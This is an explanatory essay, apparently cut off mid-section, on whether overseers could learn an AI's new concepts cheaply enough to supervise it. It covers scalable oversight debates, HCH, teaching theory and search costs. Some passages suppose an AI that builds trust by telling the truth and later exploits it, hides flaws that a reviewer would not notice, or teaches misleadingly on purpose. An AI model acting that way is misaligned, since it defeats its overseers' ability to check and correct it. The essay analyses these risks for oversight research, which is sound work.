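# Whether understanding a new concept is far cheaper than discovering it

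## What it means to discover, check and understand a concept

Mathematicians took centuries to discover calculus, and schools now teach it to teenagers in about a year. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, conclude from cases like this that people could supervise an AI that thinks with concepts they lack. They argue that the AI could explain those concepts with a small fraction of the effort it took to discover them. If that is right, even an AI far ahead of its supervisors could teach them enough to oversee it.

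The question has become practical. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Engineers know how to read code, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect that automated research could also produce results that people struggle to follow, for instance because they involve new mathematics.

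### Supervising a system that knows more

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The overseer is the person or group responsible for judging the AI system's work. In some studies, a weaker AI takes that role. For example, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capabilities of the overseer and the system being overseen.

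Researchers disagree about what the overseer has to know. Bowman and colleagues ask for supervision that stays reliable, whether it comes as labels, critiques or the reward signals used to train a model. This does not require the overseer to learn what the AI knows. In their experiment, hired participants answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that had broad knowledge but was often wrong. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a story too long to finish in the five minutes allowed. The participants beat the chatbot by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. (Each task had only five participants, and the results exclude one person per task who did far better than the rest without help.) The experiment measured only whether answers were correct, so participants could have answered more questions about law or medicine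 correctly without understanding either subject better.

Chan and colleagues set a higher standard. By their definition, an actor has oversight of AI research only to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. A dependable way of checking answers might be enough under the lower standard, but the higher one requires someone to learn, so it matters how much effort learning takes.

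### Checking without understanding

Checking a result means establishing that it is correct. This often takes much less work than producing the result, and the difference in difficulty is called the generator–verifier gap. Wei gives sudoku as an example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Filling in the grid means trying many candidates, while confirming a finished grid is trivial. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to the effort of search. Anyone who can recognise a solution can in principle find one by proposing candidates and testing each in turn, so the difference between finding and checking is the number of candidates to test.

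Checking an answer is not always easier than finding it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and Wei points out that a new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Checking can also be harder in mathematics. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of two networks of points and links that differ in structure. It is easy to produce such a pair by copying a network and adding a link, but it can be far harder to tell whether two given networks differ or are the same network with the points relabelled.

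*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts the gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. A language model has a factual gap if it can confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital when asked. The puzzles above are examples of computational gaps. The paper's example of an aesthetic gap is Shakespeare, whose brilliance people can recognise without being able to explain it, let alone match it.

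A person can judge a thing well without understanding it. Suppose someone is told that 8,051 is the product of the primes 83 and 97. They can confirm this with one multiplication, whereas finding the factors by trying each prime in order would have taken 23 divisions. But they learn nothing from the multiplication about how to find factors, so it wouldn't help them factor 8,633.

Now suppose the announcer adds an explanation. The first square above 8,051 is 8,100, which is 90². The difference is 49, which is 7². So 8,051 is 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always splits: (90 − 7)(90 + 7) is 83 × 97. With this in hand, 8,633 takes half a minute. The next square up is 93², or 8,649, the difference is 16, and the factors are 89 and 97. (The trick is quick only when the two factors lie close together, which is also worth knowing and which the multiplication would never have revealed.)

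A reader can check every line of a proof without understanding why the theorem is true. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) gives the example of the theorem that if two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 is 2² + 1², 13 is 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 4² + 7². One proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and regroups the terms into (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm each step, but Avigad still finds the result mysterious. A second proof treats a² + b² as a measure of the size of the complex number a + bi, where i is a square root of −1, and shows that the size of a product is the product of the sizes. The theorem then follows immediately, but readers who don't know complex numbers have to study them before this better proof is useful to them.

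A computer can check a proof that no person understands. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a machine can check every step. Avigad mentions programs for solving logic problems that produce proofs terabytes long, which no one will read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computation to prove that four colours suffice for any map. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about correctness.

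### Four levels of understanding

Understanding is harder to define than checking because it comes in degrees. Avigad proposes treating it as a set of abilities. A teacher who is asked what it means for a pupil to understand something will probably describe what the pupil can do. The abilities fall roughly into four levels: following an explanation, judging whether it is sound, applying the concept to new cases, and extending it.

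Completing the square, a standard way of solving quadratic equations, illustrates all four. To solve x² + 6x + 5 = 0, we first move the 5 across to get x² + 6x = −5. We then halve the 6, square it, and add the resulting 9 to both sides. The left side becomes (x + 3)² and the right side becomes 4, so x + 3 is 2 or −2, and x is −1 or −5. A pupil can check the answer in seconds by putting −1 and −5 back into the equation, without understanding the method.

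A pupil who follows the solution can say what permits each line. Asked why we may add 9, for example, they can answer that we add it to both sides. This is real understanding, but it is limited. Avigad observes that mathematicians quite often verify a proof line by line and still feel they have not fully understood it. Hamami and Morris (2023) offer a possible explanation in *Understanding in Mathematics*. On their account, understanding a proof amounts to rationally reconstructing the plan behind it. The plan here is to make a perfect square, so that we can solve the equation by taking a square root. A pupil who sees the plan could have predicted the 9 before it appeared.

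A teacher can test a pupil's ability to judge solutions by handing over several worked ones, some correct and some faulty, without revealing which are which. One of the faulty ones might turn x² + 8x + 3 = 0 into x² + 8x = −3, then into (x + 4)² = −3, and conclude that no real number solves the equation. The solver added 16 to the left side but not to the right, which should be 13, so the equation has two real solutions. The correct solutions matter as much as the faulty ones, because without them a pupil who rejected everything would pass.

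Using the concept means applying it without being told that it applies. A pupil asked for the smallest value of x² − 10x + 31 has no equation to solve, but can rewrite the expression as (x − 5)² + 6 and see that the answer is 6. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose the same kind of test for a machine's concepts. In their hypothetical case, an AI teaches a player a superhuman chess concept through examples and quizzes. An examiner then shows the player new positions and counts how often the player and the machine agree on whether the concept applies.

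The last level, extending, requires something the lesson did not contain. For example, a pupil might try the same trick on a cubic, such as x³ + 6x² + 5x = 1. The cube of x + 2 is x³ + 6x² + 12x + 8, which matches the first two terms but not the third. A pupil who works this out has found, without being told, that the trick removes the squared term from a cubic but generally leaves an x term, so it simplifies the equation without solving it.

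These levels do not always build on one another. A pupil drilled on the recipe may use it correctly on fifty equations with no idea why it works, so a test of use needs problems that look unlike the drill. Not every job requires the top level. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, wants a society to keep people who can interpret, test, extend and challenge the proofs that machines produce, which covers most of the levels. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which staff at AI companies would explain AI-assisted work to independent auditors without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. The staff would need a thorough understanding of a system's design and of how its code behaves, good familiarity with the key findings, and much less understanding of why a model behaves as it does, since hardly anyone in the industry could explain that.

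### Counting the cost

Whether understanding is cheap depends on what goes on the bill. Discovery costs D, which covers all the effort spent finding the concept, failed attempts included. Making a good explanation costs E. Then each of n learners pays P for prerequisites, meaning whatever they must already know before the explanation can work, and T for the lesson itself. The claim is that

E + n(P + T) is far below D.

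The distinction between effort spent once and effort spent by every reader comes from Olah and Carter (2017). *Research Debt* gives the total effort of communicating an idea as roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining it, b is the effort each reader spends understanding it, and N is the number of readers. An explainer who puts in less effort leaves more for every reader. Olah and Carter also warn that good explanations often transform the idea, which can take as much effort as the original discovery, so the effort of explaining isn't necessarily small.

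In a hypothetical example, fifty researchers each spend 20,000 hours finding a concept, so D is 1,000,000 hours. Producing the explanation takes 2,000 hours, the lesson takes 100, and the prerequisites take 4,000, or about two years of full-time study.

| Learners (n) | E + nT, prerequisites left out | E + n(P + T), prerequisites counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 hours (0.2% of D) | 6,100 hours (0.6% of D) |
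| 10 | 3,000 hours (0.3% of D) | 43,000 hours (4.3% of D) |
| 1,000 | 102,000 hours (10% of D) | 4,102,000 hours (410% of D) |

Understanding a concept takes ten learners together about 1/333 of the effort of discovering it if we leave out prerequisites, and about 1/23 if we count them. For a thousand learners, whether understanding takes far less effort than discovery depends on whether we count prerequisites.

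Which column is right depends on the learners. The background adds no hours for someone who already has it, and the full 4,000 for someone who would acquire it only for this concept. Most people are somewhere in between, having studied the background for other reasons and having other uses for it. A fair comparison might also count the education of the fifty researchers. Adding the same 4,000 hours for each of them would raise D by a fifth.

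The number of learners, n, should be stated with the same care. The calculus comparison sets the entire discovery against one pupil's year, which implicitly takes n to be 1, but an overseer might well be a small group. The audits of Bodkin and colleagues require only that each key aspect of a piece of work has a responsible person who understands it, not that any one person understands everything.

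An estimate of T is of little use unless we know which of the four levels of understanding it is for. A hundred hours might be enough to follow an explanation but far too little to extend the concept. It also matters who does the work. If an AI makes the discovery and writes the explanation, it does the work in D and E, but people still have to find time for n(P + T).

T may also be infinite for some concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on studying the internal workings of AI models, considers the concepts that a machine has and people lack. People could learn some of these concepts with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. Others, if there are any, could not be translated into human terms at all. The paper calls these alien concepts, and no value of E would produce a lesson that works for them.

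## The argument over whether overseers could learn an AI's concepts

Even if someone could translate all of an AI's concepts into human terms, its overseers might not be able to learn them in time. AI safety researchers have argued about this for years, mostly in online essays and comments, so many of the arguments are informal and some are only a few lines long.

The best-known exchange dates from June 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would by default kill everyone. One of the reasons concerns oversight. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI whose actions people can fully understand in advance "is much weaker than humans in that domain", a line that a defender quotes under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay that revisits the list four years later.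 People could not be sure of fully understanding in advance even the actions of an equally intelligent person who was trying to fool them.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, replied a week later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted about half the list. But he thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong, and certainly too confident, that people couldn't verify an AI's contributions to work such as safety research. Christiano argued that in almost every branch of research and development, it is much easier to verify work than to produce it.

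Yudkowsky and Christiano were both talking about more than concepts. Yudkowsky's standard is foreseeing everything a plan will do, which is hard even when the plan contains no new ideas. Much of what Christiano had in mind was ordinary checking, and new concepts came up when a reader asked him for five or ten examples.

### Recognising an idea one could not have had

Two of Christiano's examples concern new ideas. He wrote that a mediocre researcher in theoretical computer science can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, even in areas that nobody has yet formalised. He also wrote that it is much easier to confirm that quantum mechanics or general relativity accounts well for what physicists observe than to invent either theory.

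Christiano's other examples are mostly products, and he attached conditions to them. He thought software is easier to judge than to write if the judge can try the program, get a clear explanation of what the programmer did and why, and have the programmer write good tests. A machine learning paper seldom contains enough information to judge it, so a reader may need the code or an independent replication. He was most confident about computer chips, when the judge can run experiments on them. He thought judging is also easier than producing in philosophy and AI safety research, particularly if the ideas have to come with a convincing justification, but he admitted that the evidence there is less objective and that other people's intuitions differ.

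These conditions amount to having an author who is still available and willing to answer questions. An AI could meet them better than most human authors do, since it can answer at any hour and write as many tests as anyone wants.

The examples also assume a qualified judge. Christiano's mediocre computer scientist and the physicist who can tell that general relativity works had both spent years learning the prerequisites before the new idea arrived. Their experience suggests that someone who is only one idea behind can judge that idea with little effort, but an overseer might be twenty ideas behind and need to learn nineteen others first.

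Another reader made a similar objection about complexity, arguing that some plans must be too complex for any person to verify unless the difficulty of verifying levels off within human ability. The reader thought the outcome would then depend on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, people can use weaker systems to help them produce plans they can still verify, but if it is fast, they may pass the limit of their understanding before they notice it. Someone else in the thread agreed that verification is much easier than generation but denied that it is easy enough. That is a separate objection, because verification could take a tiny fraction of the effort of generation and still take more effort than people can manage.

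### Knowing what to ask

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who studies which concepts different minds would share, gave a reason to doubt even the relative claim. He argued that in most fields recognising expertise is no easier than having it, because the hard part is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. Someone objected that a person who can't hack can still see whether a hack works. Wentworth answered that a good hacker also cares whether other people can read and later modify the code, which an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. He added that clear examples are rare because it is hard for outsiders to see into such work.

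The point applies with some force to new concepts, since much of what a concept does is direct attention. A doctor who has never met the idea of a control group might read that 70 of 100 patients recovered after a treatment. She could confirm the count, follow the reasoning and find nothing wrong, and it wouldn't occur to her to ask how many would have recovered anyway. But the example also supports Christiano, because doctors took a very long time to find that question, and she would need only a few minutes to see why it matters once somebody raised it.

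In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to this assumption. If verifying solutions were generally easy, people could safely delegate almost anything, but he doubts that it is, citing household goods such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. In the discussion, he gave the example of a badly placed chair or screen, which makes people hold their heads at an awkward angle without noticing. Their necks hurt only hours later, and finding the cause takes some investigation. Buyers can get the properties they know how to test for, but those rarely include everything they care about. A researcher who shares Christiano's view replied that this refutes the claim that verification is easy, not the claim that it is easier than producing a solution. The researcher argued that a buyer who overlooks a flaw in a refrigerator would still find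 it harder to build a better one.

Wentworth also puts the problem directly in terms of concepts in his essay *Alignment as Translation*. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Wentworth argues that as AI systems come closer to knowing everything, the interface becomes the limit on what people can do with them, and that the main difficulty in building one is that the user and the AI divide up the world differently.

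His sharpest example, from computing, is a case where producing something is trivial but verifying it is in general impossible. Anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, such as a single line that prints a word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Christiano replied that the same thing happens with sand. If the task is to make a pile more than six inches high, anyone can make a twelve-inch pile, but checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments. The sensible response is to ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answered that this is less reassuring when the other party is an adversary, who will look for a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't.

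Christiano answered that other AI systems could look for the trick. An attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to watch everything, but the flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. He had looked at entries from a contest for programs that appear innocent but secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks quickly once someone explained them. He asked for a counterexample, a real flaw that is very hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth thought people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so not having seen any proved little. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, which would at least make the dispute measurable.

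An overseer could ask for a new concept to be explained in familiar terms, but such an explanation may not be available, or it may be worse. For example, the theorem about sums of two squares has a proof that needs only school algebra, but that proof leaves the result mysterious in a way that others don't, and an overseer who accepted only familiar terms would be left with it.

Asking a second AI what is wrong also helps less with a missing concept than with a bug. If the second AI names an idea that a theory lacks, a researcher can usually judge whether the idea matters, but the researcher has nothing to examine if the AI replies that nothing is missing.

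### An idealised overseer

Before this exchange, Christiano had tried to state more precisely what an overseer would need to know. His attempt begins with a thought experiment called HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may pass parts of it to copies of themselves. Each copy may do the same, until the questions are small enough to answer directly. Someone choosing where to live, for instance, could ask a different copy about each city. Those copies could ask others about each neighbourhood, and they in turn could ask others about its safety, prices and parks. Each copy then passes its answer back to whoever asked. No copy ever sees the whole problem, and a budget limits the total work.

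Nobody could assemble that many copies of a person, so researchers use HCH as an idealized model of what people could work out if they had almost unlimited time and had to express all their reasoning in explicit pieces. HCH could in principle carry out an AI's calculations by hand, with each copy doing one multiplication. It would then reach the AI's answers, but it might not understand why anyone should believe them.

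Christiano calls the missing ingredient ascription universality. Shah devoted an issue of the Alignment Newsletter to it, with plagiarism as his motivating example. An AI asked to write original fiction copies passages from an obscure book. The overseer may miss this even if it is smarter than the AI, because no one can search every book. A universal overseer would know whatever the AI knows, including where the passages came from.

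The definition has two parts. The first says when one set of beliefs is better informed than another. Let X be some quantity, such as the number of copied passages. Write E for our own expectation, E₁ for the overseer's, and Φ for anything we might learn about what the overseer and the AI believe. The overseer's beliefs dominate the AI's, from our point of view, if for every X and (roughly) every Φ

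E[X | Φ] = E[E₁(X) | Φ].

The overseer passes the test if, whatever we learn about its beliefs and the AI's, our best estimate of X equals the estimate we expect the overseer to have. Suppose we learn that the overseer expects no copied passages and the AI expects twelve. If we would move our estimate towards twelve because the AI is in a position to know, the overseer fails.

The second part deals with an AI that doesn't report its beliefs. Asking the AI isn't enough, so the overseer has to do better than any beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to it, including those we might ascribe by inspecting its code and memory. A way of ascribing beliefs is unreasonable if it supplies the difficult reasoning instead of finding it in the AI. For example, a program that answers yes to every question will answer yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but we shouldn't credit it with knowing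 any number theory.

This requires the overseer to reach every conclusion that the AI has good grounds for, on any subject, but not necessarily through the same concepts. If an AI uses an unfamiliar idea to predict that a bridge will fail, an overseer who predicts the failure by ordinary engineering meets the requirement. The difficulty arises when only the unfamiliar idea leads to the prediction.

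Shah was unsure that any overseer could meet the standard, because some knowledge comes in a form far removed from language. A detailed physical simulation of a town might in some sense contain the knowledge of whether its people are happy, even though no part of it refers to people or happiness. An overseer would have to find that knowledge and state it in plain English.

### Ramanujan

Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019) uses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a test case. Ramanujan, who died in 1920, wrote down nearly 3,900 results, often without proofs, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning was enough to prove them, but he knows of no mathematician since who has thought as Ramanujan did. He therefore doubts that HCH could reproduce the intuitions of an AI that reasoned in a similar way.

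In one story Zhu quotes, Ramanujan solves a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x, given that n is between 50 and 500. Ramanujan gave a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on without end, and it solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When his friend P. C. Mahalanobis asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

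The reasoning is not hard to follow with some help. The numbers to the left add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives 2x² = n(n + 1). Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 to both sides turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, p² − 2q² = 1, which mathematicians have long solved with the continued fraction for the square root of 2, 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting this fraction off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408, and every second one gives a solution. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is just too short. The next solution, 577/408, gives n = 288 and x = 204.

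A commenter on Zhu's essay used this puzzle to argue that the legend is misleading, because an experienced mathematician could see the link to Pell's equation within a minute and the step from there to continued fractions is standard. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks that Ramanujan filled before he went to Cambridge. Berndt is convinced that Ramanujan worked everything out. Ramanujan's famous remark from a hospital bed, that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as a sum of two cubes in two ways, repeated a fact he had already written in a notebook. If Berndt is right, Ramanujan differed from other great mathematicians only in degree, and the case offers little evidence of a kind of thinking that other people can't share.

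It still separates two things an overseer might hope to learn, how to understand an answer and how to see the links that lead to one. A reader who follows the derivation above understands the answer and could solve the puzzle again with different limits, but following it doesn't teach them to think of continued fractions when they hear a puzzle about houses. That ability seems to come from years of practice with a particular kind of mathematics, and no explanation of a single result supplies it.

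The proofs also came slowly. According to a passage Zhu quotes, researchers were finding unsuspected results behind passing remarks in Ramanujan's papers as late as 2011 and 2012. But by then nobody could ask him what he had meant, so mathematicians had to work from bare statements, which is closer to rediscovery than to learning from a teacher. An AI that is available to answer questions could spare its overseers much of that work, so the delay is better evidence of how slow the work is without an explanation than of how much an explanation could help.

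### The cost of understanding a reasoner

In the comments, Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, questioned Christiano's assumption that universality requires only a small constant factor more computation. Under that assumption, if HCH can run some computation in N steps, then kN steps should be enough for HCH to gain all the knowledge contained in that computation. Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the reasoner, work out why its methods succeed, and then reason in the same way, which might require new theory. For example, to understand an AI that guesses theorems as Ramanujan did, HCH might first need a good account of how to be rationally uncertain about mathematical facts. Dai saw no reason why the number of steps needed for all this should grow only in proportion to N.

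If k is 10, a reasoner that runs in 1,000 steps takes 10,000 steps to understand, and one that runs in a million takes ten million. If the number of steps needed for understanding grew with the square of N instead, the first would take a million steps and the second a trillion.

But the kN budget compares understanding with running the reasoner, whereas the argument from calculus compares it with discovery. Suppose that a single run of the second reasoner takes a million steps, and that developing it took a billion times as many, or 10¹⁵. Understanding it in a trillion steps, the square of a million, would then take a million times as many steps as running it but only a thousandth as many as developing it. Dai could therefore be right about the square, and understanding would still take far less computation than discovery. But an overseer who needs to follow the AI's work as it happens has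 reason to care about the comparison with running.

Dai also concluded that if overseers must understand everything an AI does while they train it, they are in effect programming it by hand, with many small nudges. Dai thought methods that require this were unlikely to keep pace with developers who train first and try to understand later, if at all.

One commenter suggested a weaker rule, under which overseers could treat anything they can't understand within kN steps as a problem and reject it. The commenter doubted that Christiano was proposing this. The rule would cap the otherwise open-ended effort of understanding, but overseers would miss opportunities. Christiano has described this dilemma using the example of an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator in a certain way and gives an inscrutable argument from physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they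 can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

Christiano's own answer to the Ramanujan problem was that an overseer may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If a process has produced many true statements, people can trust it on the next one without knowing how it operates. The overseer has to do more only when the process knows something relevant that its record doesn't reveal. The worrying case is a process that tells the truth to gain trust and plans to exploit that trust later, in which case the overseer has to know about the plan.

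A track record can't by itself show whether the process is reliable where people can't check it. Suppose the process is either reliable everywhere or reliable only where people can check. Both possibilities predict success on every statement people check, so even a thousand successes don't change the odds between them. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the process is reliable everywhere stays at 50 per cent. Dai worried that the true probability could be close to that. Christiano asked where the number came from, and added that unreliability outside the checked cases is probably not catastrophic unless the process is also pursuing a goal of its own.

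In this answer, Christiano gives up much of what the calculus argument is meant to show. He no longer needs overseers to learn the AI's concepts in every case, only to know the facts that the AI knows, which he describes as narrower than fully understanding what it is doing. His example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Running a regression is much quicker than choosing a good line by hand, but he thinks the regression probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't.

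### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute comes from different ideas of how well an overseer must understand. Christiano usually means that the overseer can, with help, judge whether an idea is good or bad. Zhu and Dai ask whether people could reason as the machine does, which comes closer to extending a concept than to judging it. Yudkowsky sets a higher standard, that the overseer foresee all the effects of a plan, which takes knowledge of the world as well as of the ideas behind the plan. People could therefore learn many of an AI's concepts with little effort and still fall short of Yudkowsky's standard.

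Success at one level of understanding also does not guarantee success at another. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the error. His method could still prove that five colours are enough, so his readers had learned something they could use. But they had followed his argument and misjudged it, even though nobody was trying to mislead them.

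Whether the AI tries to help its overseers understand its concepts matters as much as how well they must understand them. In all of Christiano's examples, the author gains by being understood. He defends extending them to AI with an analogy to computer hardware. Someone who tries as hard as possible to make chips that people will think are useful generally ends up making useful chips. Making chips that only seem useful is also possible, but he believes it is much harder, and that recognising an argument against such a chip is easier than designing the chip. His critics reply that nobody can generalise from honest cases to dishonest ones, because a teacher who misleads on purpose can make a subject harder to learn than it would be without a teacher.

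The remaining disagreement is over how much harder it becomes for overseers to learn an AI's concepts as the AI gets further ahead. Both sides can cite the same evidence. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* notes that, as of April 2026, AI models were much better than its author at finding security flaws but did almost nothing the author couldn't have understood if the models had narrated their work. The essay concludes that Christiano's predictions held up better than Yudkowsky's over the intervening four years. But it also attributes much of the models' advantage to speed and diligence, such as reading all of a program's source code and trying dozens of possibilities overnight. An overseer can follow this work because it uses concepts that security researchers already have, so it provides little evidence about whether people can learn new ones.

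A commenter who defends Yudkowsky makes the more relevant point about time. Yudkowsky has used the hypothetical example of an AI designing microscopic machines to destroy the world's advanced computer chips, as a drastic step to prevent dangerous AI. People might be able to understand such a design in principle, but the commenter thinks it would plausibly take them months or years to understand it deeply. They would also have to make sure that the machines attack nothing else. They might have to decide whether to use the machines before they could finish this work.

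One objection in the reappraisal is that Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", and that he never says how far ahead an AI must be before people can no longer follow it. The objection is fair, but Christiano's examples don't locate that point either. They show that learning a concept takes much less work than discovering it, but people could still fall behind. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI produces one new concept a week, each building on the last, and that discovering each takes the equivalent of a million hours of work, while learning it takes a person 100 hours, a ten-thousandth as much. A person who studies 40 hours a week would learn about 20 concepts in a year, while the AI would produce 52. Three people could keep up by dividing the concepts among themselves, but only if each could learn a concept without first learning the ones before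 it.

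## What theory says about searching and being taught

The ten-thousandfold ratio in that example is invented, but theorists can calculate how much a teacher reduces the work of learning for simplified models of learners. The reduction ranges from none to an enormous factor.

A lock might have 40 up-or-down switches and open for only one pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can pass it on in 40 bits, one for each switch. Finding it without being told could take up to 2⁴⁰ attempts, about 1.1 trillion, if each attempt reveals only whether the lock opened. At a million attempts a second, that would take nearly 13 days. With 80 switches, the message is only twice as long, but the search could take up to 38 billion years at the same rate.

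The same arithmetic applies to any rule specified by 40 yes-or-no choices, provided that a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one. If the lock clicked whenever a switch moved into its correct position, 40 attempts would be enough, and a teacher would save hardly any work. Discoverers usually get some clues, since a half-right theory often makes some correct predictions, so a trillion to one is the extreme case.

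### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin extended blind search to every problem whose solutions we can recognise. His method runs every possible computer program side by side. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the running time, so short programs get most of it. Whenever a program produces an output, the method tests whether that output solves the problem. According to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, if some program of l bits solves the problem in time t, including the time for the test, the search finishes within 2ˡ × t.

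Suppose the program is 40 bits long and takes one second to run. Someone who receives the program has the solution in a second, while the search could take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 35,000 years. A searcher whose programming language expresses the same program in 30 bits would need at most about 34 years. Every ten bits that a searcher's starting concepts cut from the program can thus make discovery about a thousand times faster.

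The bound is an upper limit, and people with clues do much better. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, calls the method impractical in this form because the constant factors are so large. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether a method of this kind could avoid the exponential growth with program length. Levin's search also depends on the test. If nobody can recognise a solution, the search has no way to stop, and a person who is given the answer has to take it on trust.

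### Teaching by example

A teacher can state a rule only in a language the pupil understands. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) considers a teacher who has no such language and can only show examples, each labelled as fitting the concept or not.

They start from a known set of concepts, C. For each concept c in the set, they look for the smallest collection T of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in C. The teaching dimension is the size of that collection for the concept that needs the most examples:

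TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over T of |T|).

The lesson has to work for any pupil who chooses only concepts that fit the examples. Without this rule, teacher and pupil could number the concepts beforehand and use the seventh example as a code for the seventh concept.

Another example is a dial with a million settings and an alarm that sounds only at or above an unknown threshold. A teacher who knows the threshold can show the highest silent setting and the lowest one that sounds, which together rule out every other threshold. A pupil working alone can test the middle setting, discard half the possibilities and repeat, which takes about 20 tests because 2²⁰ is just over a million. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) also considers a pupil who sees only random settings. This pupil's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n after n examples, so an error of one in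 a million takes on the order of a million examples. Being free to choose the tests accounts for most of the reduction from a million examples to two, and having a teacher reduces the number by only a further factor of ten.

A teacher can save much more when few details matter. Suppose 100 switches control a lamp, which lights when all the switches in a certain group of three are on. The teacher turns on only those three, and the lamp lights, so no other switch is necessary. The teacher then turns off each of the three in turn, leaving the other two on, and the lamp goes out each time, so all three are necessary. These four examples identify the group among 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, whereas a pupil who starts with every switch on and turns off one at a time would need 100 tests.

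For other concepts, a teacher is no help. Imagine a million boxes, of which at most one contains a coin. If the coin is in box 7, the teacher only has to open box 7. If there is no coin, the teacher has to open every box, since any closed box might still contain one. The possible concepts are the empty set, which means no coin, and the million sets with one member, and the empty set takes a million examples to teach. Goldman and Kearns proved that this is the worst case, since the number of examples needed never exceeds the number of concepts minus one. They also proved that whenever a set of concepts reaches this limit, removing a single concept makes each of the others teachable with one example. In the coin example, telling the pupil that there is a coin removes the empty set.

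An overseer who tests an AI system's behaviour has to search through inputs one at a time. If a program misbehaves on one input in a million, that one example is enough to prove it, but proving by example that a program never misbehaves requires testing every input. Someone who can read the program may be able to settle the question by proving something about all the inputs at once.

Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, showed that some simple formulas built from "and" and "or" can be written briefly but take exponentially many examples to teach. Preparing the lesson can also be hard. Goldman and Kearns showed that finding the smallest set of examples is equivalent to a classic covering problem that is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all large cases. Even an able and honest teacher may therefore face a large E, the effort of making the explanation.

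### Showing the steps

A teacher can also show the steps that lead to an answer. Theorists have studied this mostly in AI models, which can learn from a written record of those steps, called a chain of thought.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, used a problem in which a partly correct guess gives no sign of progress. Suppose there are 64 switches, and a lamp is on when an odd number of a secret group of 32 are up. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible groups of 32, and someone who guesses 31 of the 32 correctly still predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss.

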